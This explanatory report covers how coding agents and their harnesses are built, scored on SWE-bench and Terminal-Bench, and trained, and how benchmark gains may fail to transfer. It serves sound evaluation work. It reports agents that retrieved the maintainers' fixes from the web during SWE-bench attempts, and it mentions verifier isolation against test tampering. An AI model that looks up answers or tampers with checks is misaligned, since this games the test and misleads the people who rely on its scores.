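# Optimising AI agents for coding and terminal benchmarks, and how far the gains transfer

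## How coding agents are built, tested and scored

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to do technical work, such as fixing a bug, compiling software or analysing a data file. A user describes the job in ordinary language, and the agent reads files, runs commands and edits code until it finishes or runs out of time. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used examples. Both can run in a terminal, a text window where people type commands and read the output.

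Developers measure these agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic checks. Two of the best known are SWE-bench, which draws its tasks from problem reports in real software projects, and Terminal-Bench, whose tasks range from scientific computing to network configuration. In *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor*, Terminal-Bench's makers, Merrill and Shaw (2025), say that virtually every leading AI company had used it within six months of its launch. Companies publish their scores when they release a model, and try to raise them by training the model and reworking the software around it. How much of a gain remains when conditions differ from the benchmark's depends on how the agents and the tests work.

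### The agent loop

An agent consists of a model and a harness. The model is a trained language model that takes in text and outputs text. It cannot open a file or run a program by itself. The harness is the software around the model. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) defines it as everything in the agent except the model: the loop, the tools, the handling of the conversation history and the safety controls. Many papers call it a "scaffold".

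Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, write the loop out as an algorithm, with Codex as their main example. Call the harness's running record of the session *I*. At the start, *I* holds the system prompt (a fixed block of instructions that precedes everything else), descriptions of the available tools, and the user's request. Each pass through the loop then has four steps:

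1. If *I* has grown too long for the model, the harness shortens it.
2. The harness sends *I* to the model. The model returns a response *R* and, usually, one or more tool calls, which are structured requests such as "run this shell command".
3. The harness executes the calls and collects their results, *E*.
4. The harness adds both to the record, so that *I* becomes *I* ∪ {*R*} ∪ *E*, and starts again. A response without a tool call ends the loop.

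Their worked example is a request to fix a TypeError in main.py. On the first pass, the model outputs a command to read the file, and the harness runs it and appends the contents to the record. On the second, the model locates the fault on line 42 and outputs a patch, which the harness applies. On the third, it outputs a command to run the project's tests. The test output is so long that the record now exceeds what the model can usefully process, so the harness has to cut something before the next call. The model can no longer repair what is still broken if the harness cuts the details of the failing tests, and it may start the repair again if the harness cuts the patch.

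The limit in that example is the context window, the largest input a model accepts, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Shortening the record to fit is called compaction. Codex asks the model for a summary and replaces the history with it. Compaction can lose a lot of information. Tirmazi and colleagues placed 15,000 items in a session, let Anthropic's compaction service shorten it, and asked whether particular items had been on the list. The answers were close to random guesses. The loss is probably smaller in typical coding sessions, since few depend on recalling thousands of arbitrary items, but the model can recover discarded text only by reading the files again.

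No user is present to interrupt the agent during a benchmark, so the harness needs rules for stopping. In mini-SWE-agent, a small research harness, the loop ends when the model outputs a marker that submits its work, or when the attempt reaches a limit on steps or cost (*Notes on mini-swe-agent*, 2025). The benchmark usually adds a time limit. The agent works inside a container, an isolated software environment that the tester can reset, so every attempt starts from the same files and a destructive command harms nothing outside the container. The full record of an attempt, including the model's messages, its tool calls and their results, is called a trajectory.

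### Three harnesses compared

Harnesses that share this loop differ widely in other ways. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) examined the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that each gave the model between zero and 37 tools. Across the agents, it found seven strategies for handling a history that grows too long. Three harnesses that appear often in benchmark work illustrate these differences.

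| | mini-SWE-agent | Terminus 2 | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | One: the bash command line | One: an open terminal session | 43 typed tools |
| Form of an action | A shell command | Keystrokes inside a structured reply | A call to a named tool with set arguments |
| Instructions to the model | A short template | A template that prescribes the reply format | A system prompt in 12 to 15 sections |
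| Overlong history | No remedy; the attempt crashes | A summary in three steps | Trimming of large tool outputs, then a summary |

The team behind SWE-bench wrote mini-SWE-agent as a minimal baseline, with a core loop of about 100 lines. The model does all its reading, searching and editing through Bash, the standard command language of Linux. According to the project description, each command runs in a fresh process, so changing directory in one step has no effect on the next. Each step is added to the history and nothing is removed, so a developer who opens a trajectory sees exactly what the model saw. This makes the harness convenient for research and for collecting training data.

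Terminus 2 comes from the makers of Terminal-Bench. It keeps one session open in tmux, a program that lets other software type into a terminal and read the screen. At each step the model receives the current terminal output and must reply in JSON, a structured text format, with four fields. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (Pi, Lam and colleagues, 2026) lists these as analysis, plan, commands and task complete. Because the session stays open, the model can scroll, work through menus or operate a text editor, but it can also get stuck in the editor. When the first version of Terminus, running OpenAI's GPT-4.1, tried to build a Linux kernel for Terminal-Bench, it opened the editor nano, failed to operate it and gave up. In a harness with a file-editing tool, the model would have had little reason to open nano, so the attempt tested its skill with Terminus's interface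 as well as its knowledge of kernels.

Terminus 2 also uses three model calls to compact long histories. By default, according to Harbor's *Terminus-2*, compaction begins when fewer than 8,000 tokens of the context window remain free. The model first summarises the history. In the second call, it gets only that summary and writes questions about what is missing, and in the third it answers them from the full history. The agent then continues with the system prompt, the task, the summary and the answers.

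Claude Code, a commercial product, has a far larger harness. Besides a bash tool, it has tools for reading files, searching their text and finding them by name, and each takes arguments of a fixed type. Barbaste and colleagues counted 43 tools in a copy of the source code that circulated in March 2026; the current product may differ. The harness runs read-only tools in parallel and makes those that change files wait. It also adds text to the conversation that the user did not type, such as the project's instruction file and notices that a file has changed on disk. In the version that *SWE-Milestone* (2026) tested, compaction began when the conversation filled about 80% of a 200,000-token window. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the summary keeps the user's requests and key pieces of code, but detailed instructions from early in the session may disappear.

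A larger harness does not clearly lead to a higher score. On SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, mini-SWE-agent's developers reported more than 74% in spring 2026, and Claude Code's developers reported 72.7%. Barbaste and colleagues, who collected the figures, caution that they come from different models and dates. The comparison therefore does not show how either harness would perform with the other's model. Much of the extra code in commercial harnesses is for safety, user interfaces and extensions, which a benchmark of finished tasks barely measures.

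### A Terminal-Bench task from instruction to verdict

Harbor is the software that now runs Terminal-Bench. Programmers often call such a test runner a "harness" too, but it does a different job: it wraps a complete agent in order to run it against tasks, whereas an agent's harness wraps a model. In Harbor's *Overview*, a task is a directory with five parts:

- `instruction.md` holds the text that the agent receives.
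- `environment/` holds the recipe for the container image, the snapshot of files and installed programs from which each attempt starts.
- `tests/` holds the verifier, a script that checks the result and writes a numerical reward to a file.
- `solution/` holds a worked solution, which lets reviewers confirm that the task is solvable and that the tests accept a correct answer. In Terminal-Bench a person writes or verifies it.
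- `task.toml` holds settings such as the time limit. The small example in Quesma's *The Anatomy of a Harbor Task* allows 900 seconds, one processor and 4,096 megabytes of memory.

Harbor calls one attempt a trial. In each trial, it starts the container, passes the instruction to the agent and records the agent's trajectory. Once the agent stops, the verifier examines the state of the container and Harbor reads the reward. The verifier normally doesn't check how the agent produced that state, so the agent may write a program, install an existing one or do the work by hand, provided that the final files pass.

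In one public task from the first release, the agent has to fit curves to two known peaks in a Raman spectrum, a measurement of scattered light that physicists use to identify materials, and report their parameters. Textbooks give the positions of these peaks in wavenumbers (cm⁻¹), but the data file in the container lists wavelengths in nanometres. In the attempt that Terminal-Bench describes, Terminus looked for the peaks at the textbook positions without converting the units. The fitting routine ran without an error but returned nonsensical values, including negative heights and extremely wide peaks. The agent mentioned a sanity check in its output but submitted the results anyway. The tests check the fitted values, so the attempt failed and earned no credit for opening the right file or writing a working fitting program.

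Procedural changes in later versions affect what an attempt measures. Terminal-Bench 3.0 gives agents the time limit and internet access, with instructions not to look for solutions to the task online. It also runs the verifier in a separate container that receives only the files the agent produced, which prevents many ways of tampering with the tests. Version 4.0 gives every task an eight-hour limit, set after trial runs with ample resources, and the strongest models now rarely reach it. With a short limit, an agent can fail because it is slow, even if it is able to solve the task.

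Merrill and Shaw built Harbor to improve agents as well as evaluate them, because developers kept asking how to do both. The reward that decides a verdict can also be used for reinforcement learning, which scores a model's own attempts and makes the better ones more likely. Terminus 2 has a setting that saves the token-level data this training needs. A company can therefore train a model on tasks in the same format as the benchmark's, with the same harness and the same kind of verifier.

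### How SWE-bench checks a repair

SWE-bench takes its tasks from the history of open-source Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Each task is based on a problem that a user reported (an "issue") and that the maintainers later fixed, adding new tests with the fix. The agent receives the text of the issue and a copy of the project from just before the fix. It has to change the code to fix the problem without seeing the maintainers' fix or their new tests.

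An attempt counts as solved only if it passes every test in two groups. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass on the maintainers' repaired code, so they check whether the agent fixed the reported problem. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the maintainers' repair, so they check whether the agent broke something else.

One task comes from Astropy, a Python library for astronomy. A user noticed that the function `separability_matrix` gave wrong answers when one compound model contained another. The maintainers fixed it by changing a single line and added test cases with nested models. Those cases form the fail-to-pass group, and the module's existing tests must continue to pass. The agent's fix may differ from the maintainers' as long as it passes both sets of tests.

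This makes SWE-bench narrower than Terminal-Bench. Every SWE-bench task is a change to an existing Python project, and grading covers only the changed code, whereas a Terminal-Bench task may end in a trained model, a running server or a table of numbers. The two formats are still compatible. The Terminal-Bench team added SWE-bench Verified to its dataset registry in July 2025, and Pi and colleagues ran it with Terminus 2.

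### From attempts to a leaderboard entry

The simplest score is the pass rate, or pass@1, which is the share of tasks an agent solves with one attempt each. The same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so leaderboards usually average over several attempts, which is how the research group Epoch AI describes the Terminal-Bench score. An agent that solves a task in three of five attempts scores 0.6 on it. On a benchmark of 89 tasks, each task counts for about 1.1 percentage points.

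Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* includes a September 2026 entry in which OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, run with the harness Codex CLI, scored 87.4%, plus or minus 1.8 points, a margin of one or two tasks. The entry names the harness because the score depends on both the model and the harness. The harness's tools, reply format and handling of long histories all affect whether an attempt succeeds. Some harnesses also set how much the model reasons before it acts, in ways an outside tester cannot control.

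On one Terminal-Bench task, adaptive-rejection-sampler, Harbor's public trial record lists a score of 0.60 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code and 1.00 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in Codex, apparently from five attempts each. Some of the Claude Opus 4.7 attempts timed out. Because both the model and the harness differ, this comparison alone cannot explain the gap. It could come from the quality of the solutions, the speed of the model or the number of steps each harness takes.

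Benchmark makers have tried to separate the model's effect on scores from the harness's by holding the harness fixed. The main SWE-bench board accepts any system, including ones that generate several solutions and review them before choosing, so its makers added a "Bash Only" board on which every model runs in mini-SWE-agent. Terminal-Bench's own harness, Terminus, had the same purpose. *Terminus* (2025) explains that Claude Code accepted only Anthropic's models and that companies may have designed their harnesses around the strengths of their own models. A common harness allows models to be compared under the same conditions, but it may still favour a model that happens to suit it or was trained in it, and most customers will use the model in some other harness.

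### Versions and task counts

A score also applies only to the version of the benchmark it was measured on. Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues released SWE-bench in October 2023. In August 2024, OpenAI and the SWE-bench team published SWE-bench Verified, a version whose tasks professional developers had screened for unclear descriptions and unfair tests. Terminal-Bench followed in May 2025 and has changed more often.

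| Benchmark | Release | Tasks | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | October 2023 | 2,294 | Issues from 12 Python projects |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | 500 | Subset that developers screened |
| Terminal-Bench 1.0 | May 2025 | 80 | First release |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | November 2025 | 89 | Harder tasks, more checking, the move to Harbor |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | May 2026 | 89 | Repairs to 28 tasks |
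| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | July 2026 | 74 | New tasks in seven domains |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | August 2026 | 66 | Removal of 8 tasks, repairs to 19, uniform time limit |

Terminal-Bench 3.0 was much harder than version 2.1, and the best agents started at about 34% on it. Version 4.0 was a maintenance update, despite the new first digit. Terminal-Bench's version numbers now show how each release affects old results. A change in the first digit means that testers must run the agents again, a change in the second means that they need only regrade the stored results, and a change in the third means that old scores remain valid. A higher score on one version than on another is therefore weak evidence of progress unless somebody has run the same agent on both.

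Even when the benchmark version and harness stay the same, a higher score can have several causes, and three questions help to tell them apart. The first is whether the gain holds with a different harness. A model trained with one set of tools and one reply format may have learned habits that fail elsewhere, and a harness adjusted to one model's mistakes may not help another model. The second is whether the gain holds on different tasks. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 public tasks, so a developer can read every failed trajectory and adjust the agent accordingly. The third is whether the gain holds in real work, where instructions are often incomplete, nobody has written the tests in advance, and another person has to read and maintain the code.

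## What theory says about using a benchmark score as a target

### What a higher score can consist of

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model (trains it further) and its pass rate on SWE-bench Verified rises from 60% to 70%. The model may have become a better programmer, but there are narrower explanations. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues, 2026) lists several: skill at this one family of tasks, a fit to the benchmark's format or harness, leaked test material in the training data, or some mixture. Chance could also explain the rise, because an unchanged agent's score varies from run to run.

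| Source of the gain | Example | Where the gain should disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Broad ability | The model traces faults through unfamiliar code more reliably | Nowhere |
| Skill at one kind of task | The model has practised turning problem reports into small Python fixes | Other kinds of programming |
| Familiarity with a format or harness | The model makes fewer errors in Terminus 2's JSON replies | A harness with a different reply format |
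| Memorised solutions | The training data contain the maintainers' fixes | New tasks |
| Chance | More of the borderline tasks happened to pass | A rerun of the same agent |

A narrow gain can still be useful. A customer who mostly repairs Python libraries benefits from a model that is good at that work. But the ten points don't measure programming ability in general, and treating them as if they did is a mistake.

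Differences in test-specific training can account for almost all of a large gap in scores between models, at least on older kinds of test. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 language models on MMLU, which has multiple-choice knowledge questions, and GSM8K, which has school maths problems. Models from after November 2023 beat older models by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, after adjustment for the computing power used in training. When the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same practice material for each test, the gap fell to about half a point on both.

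The newer models apparently lead on MMLU because they had more training with its multiple-choice format, and memorised answers probably don't explain the gap. On two other benchmarks the newer models had no clear lead until the researchers rewrote the questions in that format, and then a similar lead appeared. These models answered single questions, so the effect may be much larger or smaller for agents that work through a task in many steps.

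### Construct validity

Psychologists have long had to test traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. They use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, applied the idea to language models. With 29 expert reviewers, they examined 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and drew up a checklist with eight parts. Applied to coding agents, it comes to this:

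1. Define the ability. "Repairing reported faults in Python libraries" is testable in a way that "coding ability" is not.
2. Measure only that ability. An awkward interface adds a second test, as when Terminus got stuck in the editor nano.
3. Choose tasks that represent the whole range of work the claim covers.
4. Explain the limits of reused material. A revised benchmark should come with an account of what changed and how scores compare with the original's.
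5. Prepare for contamination, the presence of tasks or solutions in a model's training data. Bean and colleagues recommend checks for leaks and a held-out set of tasks, which developers cannot train or tune on.
6. Use statistics, including a margin of uncertainty for each main score.
7. Analyse the errors. If agents mostly fail because of ambiguous instructions, the score is partly a measure of luck in interpreting them.
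8. Justify the benchmark, with reasons why its tasks and scoring stand for the real work.

Only 16.0% of the benchmarks in the review came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, and 53.4% had any evidence of construct validity. The review excluded benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper, so the percentages for those could be higher or lower.

Shibaev and colleagues applied the checklist to SWE-bench Verified. One of its 12 Python projects, the web framework Django, supplies 46% of the tasks. A model that improves only on Django can therefore raise its total score almost as much as one that improves only on the other eleven. The benchmark has no safeguard against contamination, and developers commonly report scores on it without uncertainty estimates or an analysis of failures.

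SWE-bench Verified is still useful, but it supports claims about issue repair in popular Python projects better than claims about coding in general. Similarly, Bean and colleagues judged GSM8K a generally valid test of school maths, even though it came without an error analysis and contamination had probably helped to raise its scores. They asked for more clarity when people use its results to make claims about "logical reasoning". Shibaev and colleagues call the distance between score and claim a "meaning gap". Their example is the launch of the model Qwen3-Coder. Its developers reported results on eight coding benchmarks, five of which tested issue repair as SWE-bench does, and summed them up as exceptional performance in coding and agentic tasks. An outside blog then used the SWE-bench score alone to argue that Chinese models were winning.

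### Goodhart's law

A benchmark that starts out valid can become less so once developers optimise for it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when policymakers use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. In the paper's notation, *G* is the true goal, here the ability to do useful programming, and *M* is the metric, here the benchmark score. Developers can't observe *G*, so they select for a high *M*.

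In the regressional variant, the metric is the goal plus random noise, *M* = *G* + noise. Selecting for a high *M* therefore favours good luck as well as quality. If true quality and noise are normally distributed with variances *τ*² and *σ*², a candidate that scores *x* points above average is on average only *x* · *τ*²/(*τ*² + *σ*²) points better. If a team tries many system prompts and keeps the top scorer, that prompt is probably better than average, but luck probably raised its score too. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact metric.

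The extremal variant concerns scores outside the range where people first checked the metric. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's tasks have faulty tests that reject correct solutions. Among agents that score between 30% and 60%, the score may still track ability well. But an agent that already solves every sound task can raise its score only by guessing what the faulty tests expect, which has little to do with programming.

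In the causal variant, a developer can also break the link by changing something that affects the score but not the goal. Strong models tend to write valid JSON, so among models not trained for Terminus 2, valid replies probably correlate with programming skill. Training a model on the reply format raises its score but may not improve its programming. Training on leaked solutions is a cruder case, in which the developer sets the score almost directly.

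In the adversarial variant, someone has different aims from the people who rely on the metric. Benchmark makers want to measure ability, while a company may want a high score at launch. Something similar can happen within a single attempt at a task. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) at first let agents use the web while working on SWE-bench Verified. Agents running DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the maintainers' own fix in 312 of 439 attempts, compared with 4 of 445 for those running Claude models. Among the scored DeepSeek and Qwen attempts, 96% of those that retrieved the fix passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network. Liu and Han discarded the results and cut off web access. They do not suggest that any company trained its models to do this.

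Goodhart's law does not imply that gains are worthless. In the regressional model, a higher score still means higher expected quality, by an amount that depends on *τ* and *σ*. Those values cannot be derived from theory, and theory also cannot predict whether training a model on one reply format makes it better at planning its work. Measuring each source of gain requires experiments that change the harness, the tasks or the setting, except for chance, which testers can estimate from repeated runs.

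### How much scores move by chance

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve agent configurations on SWE-bench Verified ten times each with nothing changed between runs, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The configurations combined three models, two harnesses and two settings of temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. The best and worst runs of each configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

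The model's output still varied at temperature zero, a setting that should in principle make it repeat itself exactly. Rounding in parallel calculations and the way servers group requests can still change a word, which can then change the words that follow. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B produced the same first 93 tokens on a Django task and then diverged. In one run, the model searched only the file it assumed was the right one, later inserted the new method in the wrong place, and failed. In the other, it searched the whole directory and passed.

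Many tasks are borderline, meaning that an agent solves them on some attempts and fails on others. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview, running in the harness it was trained with, solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. Given five attempts, it would solve 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time. The tests used fairly weak models and harnesses without compaction, so the results of current commercial agents may vary more or less than this.

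The flip rate, the share of tasks whose outcome differs between two runs, is the useful quantity for comparing two agents. It helps determine the smallest difference that a test can reliably detect. Liu and Han found a median flip rate of 13% between reruns on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

Suppose two agents each attempt the same *n* tasks once. Their scores differ only because of flips, the tasks that one agent passes and the other fails. If *b* tasks are passed only by the first agent and *c* only by the second, the difference in scores is (*b* − *c*)/*n* and the flip rate is *f* = (*b* + *c*)/*n*. When the agents are equally good, each of the *fn* flips is equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss worth +1 or −1. The sum of *fn* such tosses has a standard deviation of √(*fn*), so the difference in scores has a standard deviation of √(*fn*)/*n* = √(*f*/*n*).

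By the usual 5% criterion, a difference counts as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard deviations. To clear that bar four times in five, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard deviations above it. The smallest detectable difference is therefore

*δ* ≈ 2.8 √(*f*/*n*).

| Tasks | Where a set of this size occurs | Detectable difference at a 13% flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 445 | SWE-bench Verified without its hardest tasks | 4.8 points |
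| 89 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 10.7 points |
| 66 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 12.4 points |
| 45 | Hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified | None |

For 45 tasks the formula gives a detectable difference of 15 points, but with a 13% flip rate the difference can be at most 13 points, even if every flip favours the same agent. In Liu and Han's exact calculation, which uses a flip rate of 14%, the chance of detecting a difference on 45 tasks is at most 62%, whatever its size. For 447 tasks their calculation gives a detectable difference of 5.2 points, so the formula slightly understates the detectable difference. The Terminal-Bench rows are valid only if its flip rate is similar to SWE-bench's, which may not be true.

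If both agents attempt every task *k* times, rerun noise shrinks by a factor of √*k*, so making five attempts at each of 89 tasks lowers the detectable difference from 10.7 points to about 4.8. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that with typical noise on SWE-bench Verified, detecting a 2-point improvement takes 9 runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36.

Running each task more times does not make up for having too few tasks. In a worked example in Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. If variation between reruns were the only source of uncertainty, that difference would fall to about 4.2. The remaining uncertainty comes from which questions are on the test, and only adding more questions can reduce it.

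### Noise from the machines

Repeating a run many times does not remove all the variation in scores, because some of it comes from the computers. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment that began when the company's Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores did not match the public leaderboard. Anthropic's system shut down any container as soon as it exceeded the task's specified memory, while the leaderboard's provider allowed brief overruns.

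Anthropic then ran the same Claude model in the same harness under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit. The pass rate was 6 points higher with no limit than under strict enforcement. Raising the limit to about three times the specified resources cut crashes from 5.8% of attempts to 2.1% but barely changed the pass rate, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit cut crashes by only another 1.6 points but raised the pass rate by almost 4, because agents could then use approaches that need a lot of memory.

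In the task bn-fit-modify, for example, which involves fitting a statistical network, some models begin by installing many data-science packages. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory before they write any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch with Python's standard library, which needs far less memory. A tight limit thus favours economical agents over those that rely on heavy tools, which do better under a loose one.

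The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten attempts each. Anthropic saw an effect in the same direction across its own models but did not test others rigorously. It advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their set-ups. That seems reasonable, though a single run on 89 tasks needs a much wider margin because of rerun noise alone.

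### Choosing the best of many variants

Developers usually test several versions of an agent, with different prompts, tools and training runs, and keep whichever scores best. Suppose a team runs each of 20 variants once, all with a true pass rate of 60%, and the score from one run has a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score will be about 63.7% on average, and the apparent gain of 3.7 points is entirely due to chance. With 5 variants the expected false gain is 2.3 points, and with 100 it is 5.0.

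Two points is realistic, because a 13% flip rate implies a standard deviation of about 2.7 points for a single run on 89 tasks.

Usually some variants really are better, so part of the gain is real. If the true pass rates of the 20 variants have a standard deviation of 1 point, the winner will score about 4.2 points above average. The regressional formula implies that only a fifth of that, about 0.8 points, is a true improvement.

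This kind of selection has affected Chatbot Arena, a prominent public ranking of models based on people's votes between pairs of answers. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Chatbot Arena let companies test several variants privately and publish only the best. In the paper's simulations, the highest score a company could expect kept rising as the number of private variants increased to 50.

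A fresh run of the winning variant removes the luck from its score, but it doesn't show whether the team has adjusted the agent to the benchmark's particular tasks. To check that, the team needs held-out tasks that played no part in choosing the variant.

### Whether better benchmarks solve the problem

Some researchers think these worries are overstated. They argue that even if developers overfit one benchmark, harder ones replace it, and gains that came only from overfitting disappear on the new ones. Moritz Hardt, who co-authored the study on training for the test task, sets out the historical case in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Researchers competed for nearly a decade on ImageNet, a public set of labelled photographs, which by the textbook rules should have ruined it as a test. Models' scores did change on other image collections, but models that ranked higher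 on ImageNet generally ranked higher on those too, including one that researchers built to be as different from ImageNet as possible.

Coding benchmarks have begun to replace tasks routinely. Terminal-Bench's maintainers now treat its task set as permanently under revision. In version 4.0 they removed two tasks that every current model solved in all five attempts and two whose solutions had become public, and they are collecting harder ones.

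Hardt doubts that rankings will hold up for language models as they did for ImageNet models. The ImageNet models were trained on the same data, whereas nobody outside a company knows how much its language model was trained for a particular test. A worse model may rank higher because it had more of this training. Even if rankings do hold up, they are little help in predicting how much of a 10-point gain will remain in another setting.

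Benchmarks also tend to be replaced late. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 benchmarks and found that nearly half were saturated, meaning that the leading models score too close together to tell apart. Older benchmarks were more often saturated, and keeping the test data private made no clear difference, although only four of the 60 were private. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) says that building each successor and getting people to adopt it is costly, and that nobody has properly measured whether benchmarks now lose their usefulness faster. Successors can also have serious faults. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a newer issue-repair benchmark, are broken.

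A more basic problem is that checking a benchmark for saturation does not detect Goodhart's law. A benchmark still seems useful when models get very different scores on it, even if the differences mostly reflect how hard each company trained for it. A new version may not reveal this either. Successive releases of Terminal-Bench share a task format and a type of verifier, so a model that owes part of its score to practice with them could keep that part when the tasks change.

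## How models are trained on tasks that resemble the benchmark

Developers train models on automatically checked tasks in two main ways. In imitation, also called supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce a stronger model's attempts. In reinforcement learning, it learns from its own attempts, and the result of the automatic check is the reward. Many developers use imitation first, then reinforcement learning. With either method, the model learns from attempts made in a particular harness.

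### Imitation

The standard procedure has four steps:

1. A strong model, the teacher, attempts thousands of tasks in containers, and the harness saves each trajectory.
2. The developer runs the tests and keeps only the trajectories that pass.
3. The developer drops or shortens trajectories that are too long for the weaker model, the student.
4. The student trains on the rest. At each step it learns to predict the teacher's response from everything that came before.

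Let *I*ₜ be the harness's record of the session before step *t*, and *R*ₜ the teacher's response, including its tool calls. Training adjusts the student's parameters *θ* to minimise

*L*(*θ*) = −Σₜ log *π*_θ(*R*ₜ | *I*ₜ),

where *π*_θ(*R*ₜ | *I*ₜ) is the probability the student gives to that response. Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, compute this loss only on text that the model generated. The student therefore reads the output of commands but doesn't learn to predict it. In the earlier example of the TypeError, it would read the contents of main.py and learn to output the patch for line 42.

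The teacher's written reasoning matters a great deal. In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 4,200 trajectories, and it scored 41% on SWE-bench Verified. When they removed the reasoning and left only the tool calls, it scored 23%.

Step 2 seems to matter less than one might expect. Pi and colleagues at NVIDIA trained the smaller Qwen3-8B on attempts at synthetic terminal tasks. The model scored 12.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 after training on all 264,207 attempts, but only 5.1% after training on the 83,448 that passed their tests. Pi and colleagues suggest that failed attempts teach a model to recover from errors. But the full set was about three times as large, which may explain the whole difference.

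Shen and colleagues avoided that problem by comparing sets of equal size, up to 7,400 trajectories. Training on strictly checked, loosely checked or unchecked trajectories gave similar scores, with no statistically significant difference. A failed attempt can still show a model how to search a project and make an intended edit. The researchers expect checking to matter more once a model has mastered those skills.

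### Reinforcement learning from test results

A model trained to imitate another model rarely becomes much better than it, and the strongest models have no better model to imitate. Reinforcement learning doesn't require one, because the model learns from its own attempts. It tries the same task several times from the same starting state, and the verifier gives each attempt a reward of 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure. Training then makes the passing attempts more likely and the failing ones less likely.

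A common version is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which dates from 2024. For a group of *G* attempts with rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G, the advantage of attempt *i* is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*) / *σ*,

where *r̄* is the group's average reward and *σ* its standard deviation. Suppose two of eight attempts pass. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each pass gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The advantages add up to zero, because two large positive values balance six small negative ones.

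| Passes out of 8 | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

So a rare success counts for more than a routine one. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) scores a failure as −1 instead of 0, which leaves the advantages unchanged because the division by *σ* cancels the scale. Some developers skip the division and only subtract the average, so the passes in the example get +0.75 and the failures −0.25.

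Every token the model generated in an attempt gets the same advantage. If a passing attempt included a pointless search, training makes that search more likely too, and only comparison across many groups corrects this. GRPO also limits each update. In the settings of Yao and colleagues, a token in a good attempt stops contributing to the update once its probability is 28% above the old value, and a token in a bad attempt stops contributing once its probability is 20% below.

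If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task. *ReToolSQL* (2026) points out that for database queries, such a group still uses a full set of attempts. One remedy is a variant called DAPO, which discards such groups before the update, according to *NGRPO* (2025).

A large share of attempts can be wasted. In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 9 billion parameters on synthetic terminal tasks, with 32 attempts per task. The model failed every attempt on about 40% of the sampled tasks. On an easier collection, it eventually solved so many tasks on every attempt that each training step took seven times the minimum number of attempts.

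If a model solves a task with probability *p*, the chance that a group of *G* attempts contains both passes and failures is 1 − *p*^G − (1 − *p*)^G. At a 2% solve rate, that chance is 15% with eight attempts and 48% with 32. Training therefore concentrates on tasks that the model solves some of the time in that harness. If its attempts fail mainly because it writes invalid JSON, the passes in each group will be the attempts with valid JSON, and the model will learn the format before it learns anything about the task.

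Reinforcement learning also requires the model to succeed occasionally at the start, so weak models usually need imitation learning first. The table shows each group's results in the harness it used for training.

| Study | Model | Test | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pi and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 2.5% | 13.0% | – |
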